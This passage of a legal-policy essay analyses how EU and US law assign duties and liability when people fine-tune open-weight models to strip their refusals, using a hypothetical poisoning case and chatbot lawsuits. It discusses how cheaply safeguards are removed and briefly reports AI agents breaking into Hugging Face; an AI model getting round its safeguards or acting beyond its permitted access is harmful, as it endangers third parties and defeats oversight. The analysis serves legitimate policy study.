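That advice is realistic, but a modifier can remove most safeguards built in before release. For an open-weight model, the law therefore depends heavily on the assessment before release and on the developer's willingness to withhold the weights if the results are bad.

### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of some open models from three of the basic duties: documenting the model for the authorities, documenting it for businesses that build on it, and appointing an EU representative. Legislators reasoned that open models help research and the economy, and that publishing the weights already makes a model fairly transparent. But people can't tell from the weights what was in the training data, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data.

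Many open-weight models won't qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and the developer must publish the weights, the model's design and information about how to use it. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires businesses above a certain size to get a separate licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail because it requires large hosting businesses to negotiate their own agreement.

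A developer can add some safety conditions without losing the exemption. It can check users' identities before they download the model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence can also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. But a licence depends on people obeying it, and the Centre for Future Generations cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence banned this.

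A model with systemic risk loses the exemption completely, however open its licence is. The larger gpt-oss model is a useful test of where that line falls. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about 7.6 × 10⁹ seconds. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, a fairly typical rate, the total was:

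7.6 × 10⁹ seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. If the estimate is right, and the Commission has not separately classed gpt-oss as a systemic-risk model, EU law did not require the worst-case test that OpenAI ran. The official total could be higher, because providers of such large models must also count the computing used to generate private training text.

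The counting rules are more lenient for distillation. A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers must count the computing used to generate those answers, if they are private, but not the computing used to train the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore be very capable relative to its official computing total. If the Commission noticed such a model, it could still add it to the systemic-risk class.

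### When does a modifier become a provider?

Suppose someone fine-tunes a published model until it stops refusing, then uploads the result. The AI Act doesn't specify when this person becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission's view is that it happens only when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission compares amounts of computing:

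C_mod > C_orig / 3

Whoever modifies a model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

For the larger gpt-oss model, the threshold of a third of the training run is 700,000 hours on an H100, or about 80 years on a single chip. Removing refusals can take only minutes, and even a full day on one chip would be about 1/29,000 of the threshold.

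Putting back knowledge that a developer filtered out takes more work, but it also falls far short of the one-third threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training text, so for a single model we can compare the amounts of text. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as much text as the models' original training, roughly 600 times less than the threshold. Those models were probably too small to count as general-purpose models, but the proportions show how far even serious retraining is from the threshold.

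If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. At the speed assumed above, one H100 would need more than two and a half years to reach even the lower figure.

The European Commission set the threshold this high to protect ordinary developers. It expects the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without becoming providers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, for example, should not need a copyright policy and a legal representative. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently meet the threshold, which is mainly forward-looking.

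The amount of computing is a poor guide to whether somebody has removed a model's safeguards, although it is a reasonable guide to how much the model has learned. Removing the safeguards from a very capable model could greatly change the risk it poses, and a significant change in systemic risk is one of the Commission's reasons for treating a modifier as a provider. The one-third figure is indicative and the guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that such a change is enough to make the modifier a provider, however little computing it took. For now the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so most modifiers face little risk of enforcement under these rules.

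The original developer seems to remain responsible for smaller changes. The Commission partly justifies the threshold by arguing that a provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change a model's systemic risk. That implies the provider should foresee at least some smaller modifications, and removing refusals is one of the most foreseeable. On this reading, the developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk has to consider copies with refusals removed in its own assessment. This duty would be a good legal basis for worst-case testing, but the guidelines don't state it explicitly.

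A lower threshold might not achieve much by itself. For most models, a modifier who became a provider would only have to document the change and the new training data. The full safety duties would apply only if the original model had systemic risk. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Someone who removes a model's safety controls for private use is therefore not covered, and a hobbyist who shares the modified model may not be either.

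### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a provider, evaluate the model, order the provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office handles general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

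The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of questions concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their security since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

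The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" "in extreme cases". If a model runs only on its developer's servers, such an order could work as completely as the American one did in June, at least for users in the EU. For an open-weight model, it would end only the downloads and hosted service that the developer itself provides.

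An order would also be harder to enforce against a developer with no business in Europe. The AI Act applies to Moonshot and Z.ai if they offer general-purpose models there, but a fine has little effect on a company with no European assets or customers. China's own rules don't make up for this. The Centre for Future Generations says China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

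Even when companies cooperate, the Commission relies heavily on what they report. Civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop ways to check claims about computing and test results. Without such checks, a provider could underestimate its computing and avoid the stricter duties, or publish the weights after a weak test.

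### California

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

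Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) describes four main duties that SB-53 places on certain developers. They must publish a risk management framework on their websites, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents. The law addresses dangers that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out largely by itself, and models that escape their developers' control.

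SB 53 defines a frontier model by computing power, not by how it is released, so a developer that publishes such a model's weights has to post its report first. The report may warn the public about what the model can do. But these duties concern disclosure and don't require safeguards that would survive modification. If a developer finds that its model is dangerous with the safeguards removed, it must deal with that finding under its own framework. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, which could matter if a company ignored or hid a bad result.

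SB 53's threshold and the EU's differ so much that the same release can have very different legal consequences under each. The table compares the two thresholds with the earlier examples and also includes SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that never became law.

| | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| One H100 chip running for a day | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| EU: modifier becomes a provider, if the original model's total is unknown and it has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² |
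| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| A third of the larger gpt-oss model's training run | 10²⁴ |
| The larger gpt-oss model's training run | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| SB 1047: fine-tuned version covered as a model in its own right | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| SB 53: frontier model | 10²⁶ |

By this estimate, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much computing to train gpt-oss before the model came under SB 53. Someone who removes a model's safety controls on a few chips would also fall far below the threshold if only their own training counts. Counting the original developer's training too would make little sense, because even the smallest change to a frontier model would then make a hobbyist responsible for publishing a corporate safety framework.

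New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared the New York and Californian bills before either was enacted and found that both covered only large developers of frontier models. That limit excludes nearly everyone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

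### The bill that tried to follow the copies

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, dealt with modified models more directly than SB 53 does. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly while the bill was in committee, it would have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning with fewer operations would not have created a new covered model.

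SB 1047 treated such lightly modified versions as derivatives of the original model, and its final text would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives enabled critical harm. In effect, a developer would have had to consider what cheap fine-tuning could do to its weights before publishing them. The EU guidelines seem to imply something close to this, but SB 1047 made it explicit.

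A good argument for giving the developer this duty is that it decides whether to publish and can test a copy with the safeguards removed beforehand. The main objection is that it can't supervise strangers. It might also be unable to promise much about a file that thousands of people can change, in which case the safest legal course would be to keep the weights closed. The strength of the objection depends on what reasonable care would have meant in practice. If a careful worst-case test was enough, developers could have met the duty and still published many models, but if they had to prevent every dangerous modification, hardly any developer of a capable open-weight model could have complied, because modifiers easily defeat the known defences.

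SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The final text limited this requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so publishing weights would not automatically have violated it. Without that limit, the requirement would have amounted to a ban on releasing the weights of covered models. But the limit also excluded the copies that nobody could recall.

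The idea of a compulsory off switch returned in 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of the US Congress proposed requiring developers to build in a way to suspend or shut down their models. Such a switch could have helped in the July incident because the models were running on OpenAI's own systems. It would not stop a downloaded copy unless the hardware also required permission to run it.

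### Banning the harmful system or its use

The EU's newest rules, which don't depend on computing thresholds, prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate or alter realistic sexual material depicting an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The EU added these prohibitions to the AI Act in July 2026, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* gives 2 December 2026 as the date they took effect.

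The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits offering a system intended to generate the material. It also prohibits offering a system that lacks adequate safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification". This second prohibition covers general-purpose products as well as apps sold for making fake nude images.

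For a modifier, this rule is very different from the one-third rule because it depends on the app's purpose. Someone who fine-tunes an image model to make such material and offers it in an app is covered even if the training took five minutes. Calling the app an experiment wouldn't help much if its design and advertising made the purpose obvious.

The original developer's liability depends largely on the word "significant", which the amended provisions don't define. Suppose a developer publishes an image model with good safeguards, and a free tool removes them in ten minutes. If running that tool is a significant technical modification, the developer is probably not liable. If it isn't, the developer may have to show that its safeguards were adequate even though anybody could remove them. The first reading would leave a large gap in liability, since ready-made tools let people with no technical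 skill remove safeguards. But the second would require something of developers that nobody yet knows how to provide.

The official explanation of the rule in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives some support to each reading. To be adequate, safeguards must account for foreseeable ways around them that don't involve significant technical modification. A developer that hears its safeguards have failed must correct the problem, but only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system. The explanation gives open-source releases as the example. This suggests that a developer has a lighter duty if it can't update every copy, though it could still be expected to fix the next version and perhaps take down the old one.

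The same explanation lists safeguards from nearly every layer. Cleaning the training data and refusal training work through the weights, while prompt design and filters belong to the harness. The list also includes usage restrictions, abuse detection and ways for people to report harmful content. A provider that runs its model through a website can use all of these, but a developer that publishes only the weights must rely mostly on data cleaning and refusal training. Data cleaning may be more durable than refusal training, but its effect on image models could be limited if a model can combine what it has learned from harmless pictures of people.

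The prohibition covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model is usually only one part of a system. A file of weights has no user interface, so its developer might argue that it has offered only a model. That argument would be much weaker if the developer also supplied a program to run the model. Anyone who puts a model stripped of its safety controls into a working app has clearly offered a system, whether or not the original developer has.

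The prohibition on use applies when a deployer, defined in the AI Act as someone who uses a system for professional purposes, sets out to generate the banned material. It applies even if the system is lawful and the deployer bypassed its safeguards. A company doesn't break this rule by using a poorly protected image generator for ordinary advertising, or by producing a forbidden image by accident. The rule depends on the deployer's purpose rather than the state of the weights, so it still applies when every technical safeguard has failed.

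The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so making such images at home is mainly a matter for national criminal law. The new prohibitions don't prevent prosecution under that law. But nobody else sees the logs when a model runs on a private computer, so the police will often learn of the offence only if the person shares an image, a victim complains, or investigators seize the machine for another reason.

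## Who pays when a modified model causes harm?

Statutes can punish people for misusing a model, but a victim who wants compensation usually has to sue under tort law, the civil law of injuries. When someone uses a modified model to hurt a stranger, the victim's best claim, other than against the attacker, is usually against the business that built a product on it. A claim against the developer of the original weights is much harder to win.

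In the Larch example, the developer publishes the weights under a licence that allows modification but forbids harmful uses. A modifier retrains a copy until it stops refusing and uploads it to a repository with the label "no limits". A small company, the deployer, downloads this copy and sells a chat app built on it, without adding a filter. A user asks the app how to poison his neighbour. The original Larch would have refused, but the modified copy answers. He follows the instructions, and his neighbour survives with permanent kidney damage.

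### From the user back to the modifier

American tort law is mostly state law, so the details vary by state. In a negligence claim, the neighbour has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person, and caused her an actual injury. She can easily prove the injury, but duty, breach and causation are generally harder to prove the further removed the defendant is from the user.

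The user poisoned her on purpose, so she can sue him for an intentional wrong and doesn't need to prove carelessness. But he may have little money, and liability insurance generally doesn't cover deliberate crimes.

The deployer chose a model advertised as having no limits and sold it to the public. A reasonable business would expect some customers to ask such a product for help with violence, and the deployer could have added a classifier as a filter. If it kept logs, they will contain the user's requests and the app's answers. The deployer will blame the user's crime, but a filter is supposed to prevent that kind of crime.

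The repository's position is less clear. American courts don't usually require one person to control another's behaviour unless the two have a special relationship, and the repository neither made the file nor dealt with the user. The neighbour could argue that the repository knew from the label what it was distributing. The repository would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Courts have not settled whether a file of weights is information in this sense. A cloud company that ran the model for its customers would find the defence harder to use, because its own machines would have produced the answer.

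The modifier deliberately removed the refusals and offered the result to everyone, so it is fairly easy to argue that he created a foreseeable danger. He can reply that security researchers use such models too, and that the label warned people what they were getting. The neighbour's bigger problem may be finding him, since people can upload models under invented names.

### Was the developer careless?

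People who create a risk of physical injury generally owe a duty of reasonable care to those they might hurt. A judge would have to decide whether this duty covers publishing weights that a stranger later alters. If it does, the injured person must identify something the developer should have done differently.

A claimant doesn't have to show that other developers take a precaution to argue that skipping it was negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owners negligent for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost in a storm. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards can already carry legal weight, because a court may use them to decide what is reasonable. For instance, if Z.ai skipped a worst-case test, a claimant could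 point out that the framework Z.ai helped to write calls for one.

Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later put the comparison into a formula. A slightly expanded version says that leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Under a cost-benefit test of negligence, a developer is careless if it omits a precaution for which B < (P₀ − P₁) × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P₀ is the probability of the harm without it, P₁ is the probability with it, and L is the size of the loss. Judges and juries rarely do the arithmetic, but it shows why a claimant may struggle to prove that omitting a removable safeguard was careless. Suppose the possible loss is $500 million. If filtering the training data would cut its probability from 1% to 0.4%, filtering is worth 0.006 × $500 million = $3 million, so a developer that could have filtered the data for $2 million but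 didn't was careless. If hardened refusals would cut the probability only to 0.99%, because someone would soon strip them out, they are worth $50,000, so a developer that saved $1 million by omitting them was not careless.

The neighbour also has to show that the precaution would have prevented her injury. The developer will argue that the user would have got the same answer from one of the thousands of other stripped models online. This is the question of marginal risk from the sixth section, applied to a single injury. If the answer was ordinary information about a common poison, the developer will probably win on this point. The neighbour has a better chance if Larch was far more capable than any other public model and the poisoning depended on that capability.

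### Does the modifier's act break the chain?

Even if publishing the weights contributed to the injury, a court may decide that the connection is too remote for the developer to pay, because of what lawyers call intervening acts. These are the deliberate choices other people made after publication. Here, the modifier removed the refusals and the user poisoned his neighbour.

An intervening act usually relieves the first defendant of liability if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, but usually doesn't if the risk of that act is what made the first defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves a guest's lock broken can't escape liability just because it was a burglar who attacked her, since the lock is meant to keep burglars out.

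The developer of Larch can hardly say it didn't expect the modification, since developers know how quickly people remove the safety controls from new models. If publishing the weights was careless because someone would remove the controls, then that removal does not excuse the developer.

But the same knowledge strengthens the case against the modifier, who knew what he was removing, and the deployer, which knew what it was buying. A court may find it fairer to make them pay than a developer that built in refusals and forbade harmful use. Foreseeing that someone will misuse a model is also different from foreseeing a particular user's plan, which the developer had no way to detect or stop.

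Kierans and colleagues would give the developer more responsibility. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they fail to secure their plants, and argue that AI companies should be liable for misuse of their systems in the same way. The comparison works well when a thief steals a closed model's weights from a badly protected server. It is weaker for published weights, because the developer gave up control openly. To hold that developer liable, the person harmed has to challenge the decision to publish, whereas nobody has to prove that a nuclear operator was wrong to run a plant.

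### Substantial alteration

The neighbour could also sue under strict product liability, which holds a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The traditional American rule applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. Old cases about factory machines are the nearest guide to how this condition applies to a model whose safeguards someone has removed.

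In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, decided by New York's highest court in 1980, a plastic-moulding machine injured a worker's hand after the factory cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. The manufacturer knew that the factory altered its machines this way. The court still found the manufacturer not liable for the design, because somebody else had destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Under this rule, Larch's developer would win the design claim even if it knew that people would remove the model's safety controls within hours.

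New York has since recognised limits to that defence. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard to continue because there was evidence that the manufacturer had purposely made the forklift usable without the guard. The neighbour could compare Larch to the forklift, since developers publish weights partly so that others can change them. The developer would answer that it meant people to adapt Larch to new tasks, not to remove its refusals.

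In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager was injured while using a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard, even when the removal defeats a claim that the design was defective. This rule might help a business that unknowingly bought a model stripped of its refusals and was harmed by it, but it does little for the neighbour. The modifier and the deployer already knew the refusals were gone, so a warning would not have changed what they did.

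Other states protect manufacturers less. California's standard jury instructions treat a later modification as a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Larch's developer would struggle to meet that test, so the neighbour might do better in California than in New York. She would still have to show that a file of weights is a product and that it was defective.

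### What the chatbot cases have decided

American courts are beginning to consider whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot app. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the Florida federal court's ruling that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This early ruling let the case continue, but no jury decided it. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen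 the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

In Larch's case, the deployer's missing filter looks like a defect in an app, but the claim against the original developer is closer to a complaint about ideas, because it concerns the information the model gave the user. American law protects information strongly. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free-speech group FIRE, discusses *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because the threat of such claims would discourage people from writing about practical subjects. FIRE fears that developers would restrict useful answers for the same reason, but it accepts that an AI system does more than a reference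 book. Unlike an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same page, Larch could have helped the user adapt a plan to his own kitchen.

*Raine v. OpenAI* may produce a fuller answer. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence (*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2025). According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

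The National Law Review reports that a California court joined *Raine* with eleven other cases in February 2026 so that one judge could manage them. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defendants' side, noted early in the year that the *Raine* court had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or what caused the death. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that the judge was still planning the litigation, which could last for years.

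In most of these cases the victim used the chatbot. The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are closer to the neighbour's case, because victims' families and survivors are suing over another person's crime. One complaint alleges that ChatGPT either failed to recognise the threat in the accused man's conversations or was never designed to do so. In September, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product at all (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families amended some of their suits, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the federal court to dismiss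 those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Another case resembles the invented one even more closely. Hindustan Times reports that a man alleges ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped the criminal charges against her in April for lack of evidence, so he may find it hard to prove that there was a plan, let alone that ChatGPT was to blame.

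In all of these cases, the company being sued ran its model as a service. None of them tests what a developer or repository owes when somebody modifies published weights, and some of the claimants' best arguments would not work there. OpenAI had the conversations on its own servers and could have ended them, whereas the developer of Larch never saw the user's question. In a suit filed in October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication before she died. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", because it already had a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text. OpenAI has yet to answer that claim in court. The developer of Larch could answer a similar claim by saying that it did build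 the guardrail, and that nobody knows how to build one a modifier can't remove.

### Europe's new rules for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes software a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud. American courts are still arguing about that question. The directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

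The Directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Weights published earlier, such as those of gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, probably remain under the 1985 law it replaces, which didn't make clear whether software was a product. But a substantially modified version counts as a new product, so a business that removes the safety controls from one of these models and sells the result after 9 December could face the new rules even if the original developer doesn't.

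If the neighbour lived in the EU and Larch came out after that date, her position would be roughly as follows.

| | How the Directive could make them liable | Their best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | As the manufacturer of the app | The app was as safe as people are entitled to expect |
| Repository | As a distributor, if it can't name an EU-based manufacturer or its own supplier within a month of her request | It only acted as an intermediary |
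| Modifier | As the manufacturer of the altered copy, if the change was substantial | He supplied it outside any business |
| Developer | As the manufacturer of the original weights | The defect arose after release and outside its control |
| User | Not covered, because the Directive applies to suppliers | None needed here, but national law still makes him liable |

The deployer is again the easiest party to sue. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses. An app that tells users how to get away with harming someone may fail this test, since other chat apps refuse such requests. The deployer could reply that a kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone can stab a person with it, but a knife doesn't come with such advice. If the court finds a defect, the deployer can't reduce what it owes by blaming the user, because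 the Directive doesn't allow a reduction on the ground that a third party contributed to the damage.

The neighbour may not have to explain how the model works, either. A court can order the deployer to disclose evidence, and if the deployer refuses, the court must presume the app is defective. If the case is still too technical for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The deployer can then try to prove otherwise.

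The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy on their own. Someone who lost their savings to a scam run with a model stripped of its safety controls, or a company hit by a cyberattack, would have to rely on other national laws. The EU had also planned a directive on fault-based claims in AI cases but abandoned it in early 2025, according to Kierans and colleagues.

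### Free software and substantial modification

The Directive often won't apply to a hobbyist who modifies a model. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading such software to an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. If a business then builds the software into a product, the business, not the hobbyist, is liable for the software's defects.

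Supplying software free of charge is not enough to qualify, because a company can do so as part of its business. A developer that publishes Larch to attract customers for its paid service would probably still be acting commercially. It is also uncertain whether weights count as open-source software. A comparison of the relevant texts on Interoperable Europe, an official EU site, shows that the AI Act's exemption mentions weights, whereas the Directive describes software with openly shared source code. Weights aren't source code in the ordinary sense, and a licence that forbids some uses may not give people enough freedom to qualify.

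A modifier who did act commercially becomes a manufacturer only if the change was substantial. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, the European Union defines a substantial modification as one that meets two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

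Removing refusals clearly increases the risk, but the modifier can dispute the first condition. A careful developer will have considered in its risk assessment that somebody might strip the model. The modifier can then argue that the developer foresaw the change, so it wasn't substantial and he isn't a manufacturer. Oddly, the more thorough the developer's worst-case test, the stronger this argument becomes. The Directive's introduction is broader and says that a change to a product's risk profile is enough to make a modification substantial. A court could use the introduction to interpret the definition, but only the definition is binding.

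A court might also look for a threshold in the AI Act, but it would have little reason to use the Commission's one-third rule, described in the previous section, to decide who compensates a victim. That rule is for determining who has to document a model. If a court did apply it, almost everyone who removes refusals would be exempt.

### Weights that nobody can update

Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, a lack of safety updates or a substantial modification, and that cause was within its control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to a modification.

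This rule is simple to apply to a hosted chatbot, because the provider can change the model or its filters at any time and so remains responsible for defects that appear later. The developer of Larch can publish a safer version but can't install it on anyone's machine. The Directive refers to the ability to "supply" updates, and uploading a new file could count as supplying one. But its introduction says that the manufacturer shouldn't be liable when installation is beyond its control, such as when the owner doesn't install an update. It also says that the Directive creates no obligation to provide updates.

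The rule hardly matters to the neighbour, because the deployer wanted a model without refusals and would have ignored any safer version. It could matter more to a hospital that would have installed a repair if the developer had supplied one. But under the rule, a developer that publishes regular updates might keep more legal responsibility than one that uploads a model and abandons it, which would discourage developers from publishing updates.

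Consent could be a bigger problem for developers. Most open-weight licences expressly allow people to modify the model. If this counts as consent to whatever they do, the safeguards were removed within the developer's control and the developer loses its defence. The Directive says that a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone connecting another product just by making it possible or failing to forbid it, but express permission to modify goes further. Larch's developer could answer that its licence forbids harmful uses, though a clause forbidding the removal of safeguards would be clearer. No court can have decided this yet, because the rules are so new.

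The neighbour can also avoid the question of control by arguing that Larch was defective on the day of its release, because anybody could remove its refusals in minutes. The developer couldn't then claim that the defect came later. It also couldn't claim that science had no way of discovering the defect, because the weakness of refusals is common knowledge. Its remaining defence would be that people aren't entitled to expect safeguards that nobody knows how to make. That defence is fairly strong for a model that offers little beyond what is already available, but weaker for one with a dangerous new ability, because the developer could have kept that model closed.

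### What a licence can and can't do

A licence is an agreement between the developer and whoever downloads the model. It can make the deployer promise not to sue the developer, limit what the developer would owe, or forbid certain uses. The neighbour never downloaded Larch or agreed to its licence, so these terms don't limit her claim. The Directive also stops manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to any injured person, including their own customers.

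Terms of use can matter more when the victim is the user. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* refers to unauthorised use, and an American court may consider what a user agreed to, but it won't necessarily enforce every term against a teenager or his family. In the Grok litigation, women are suing over sexual images that the chatbot made of them. A federal judge in California has let their proposed class action continue there, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the company is liable.

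Contracts mostly decide who bears the cost once the victim has been compensated. If several companies are liable for the same damage under the Directive, the neighbour can collect the whole amount from any of them, whatever their contracts with each other say. If a court awards her €400,000 and she collects it from the deployer, the deployer can try to recover some of it from the modifier or the developer, but Larch's licence may rule out recovery from the developer. The Directive specifically lets a company that uses a small software maker's component agree not to seek repayment from that maker.

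Businesses that use open weights often have less protection than they are used to. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, warns that a company running its own copy of a model may get no indemnity (a promise to cover its losses if someone sues), though a cloud company that hosts the model may offer one. The guide also recommends checking the licence and history of any model that someone else has modified. The deployer in the invented case apparently checked neither, and it has no contract with the modifier beyond whatever terms came with the file.

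A clause banning harmful use may help show that the developer took some care. But the neighbour can also use it as evidence that the developer foresaw the misuse, since a developer has no reason to forbid something it doesn't expect anyone to do.

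## Can liability do the work of a technical control?

Removing a model's refusals doesn't change anyone's legal duties. But liability can replace a safeguard only if the liable party can prevent the harm, can afford the damages and expects to be caught. A large company that builds a product on an open-weight model often meets those conditions. Someone who removes a model's refusals rarely does, and no developer could pay for the worst disasters.

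### The case for relying on liability

A regulator that requires a particular safeguard has to know that it works. If a law had required hardened refusals in 2025, developers would have spent money on defences that modifiers can defeat cheaply. Under liability, a developer that expects to pay for harm can choose whatever prevents that harm at the lowest cost, such as data filtering, a classifier, a delay or a decision not to publish.

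The economist Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, expresses this with a short formula. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would cause. Society does best when this total is as small as possible:

x + p(x)h

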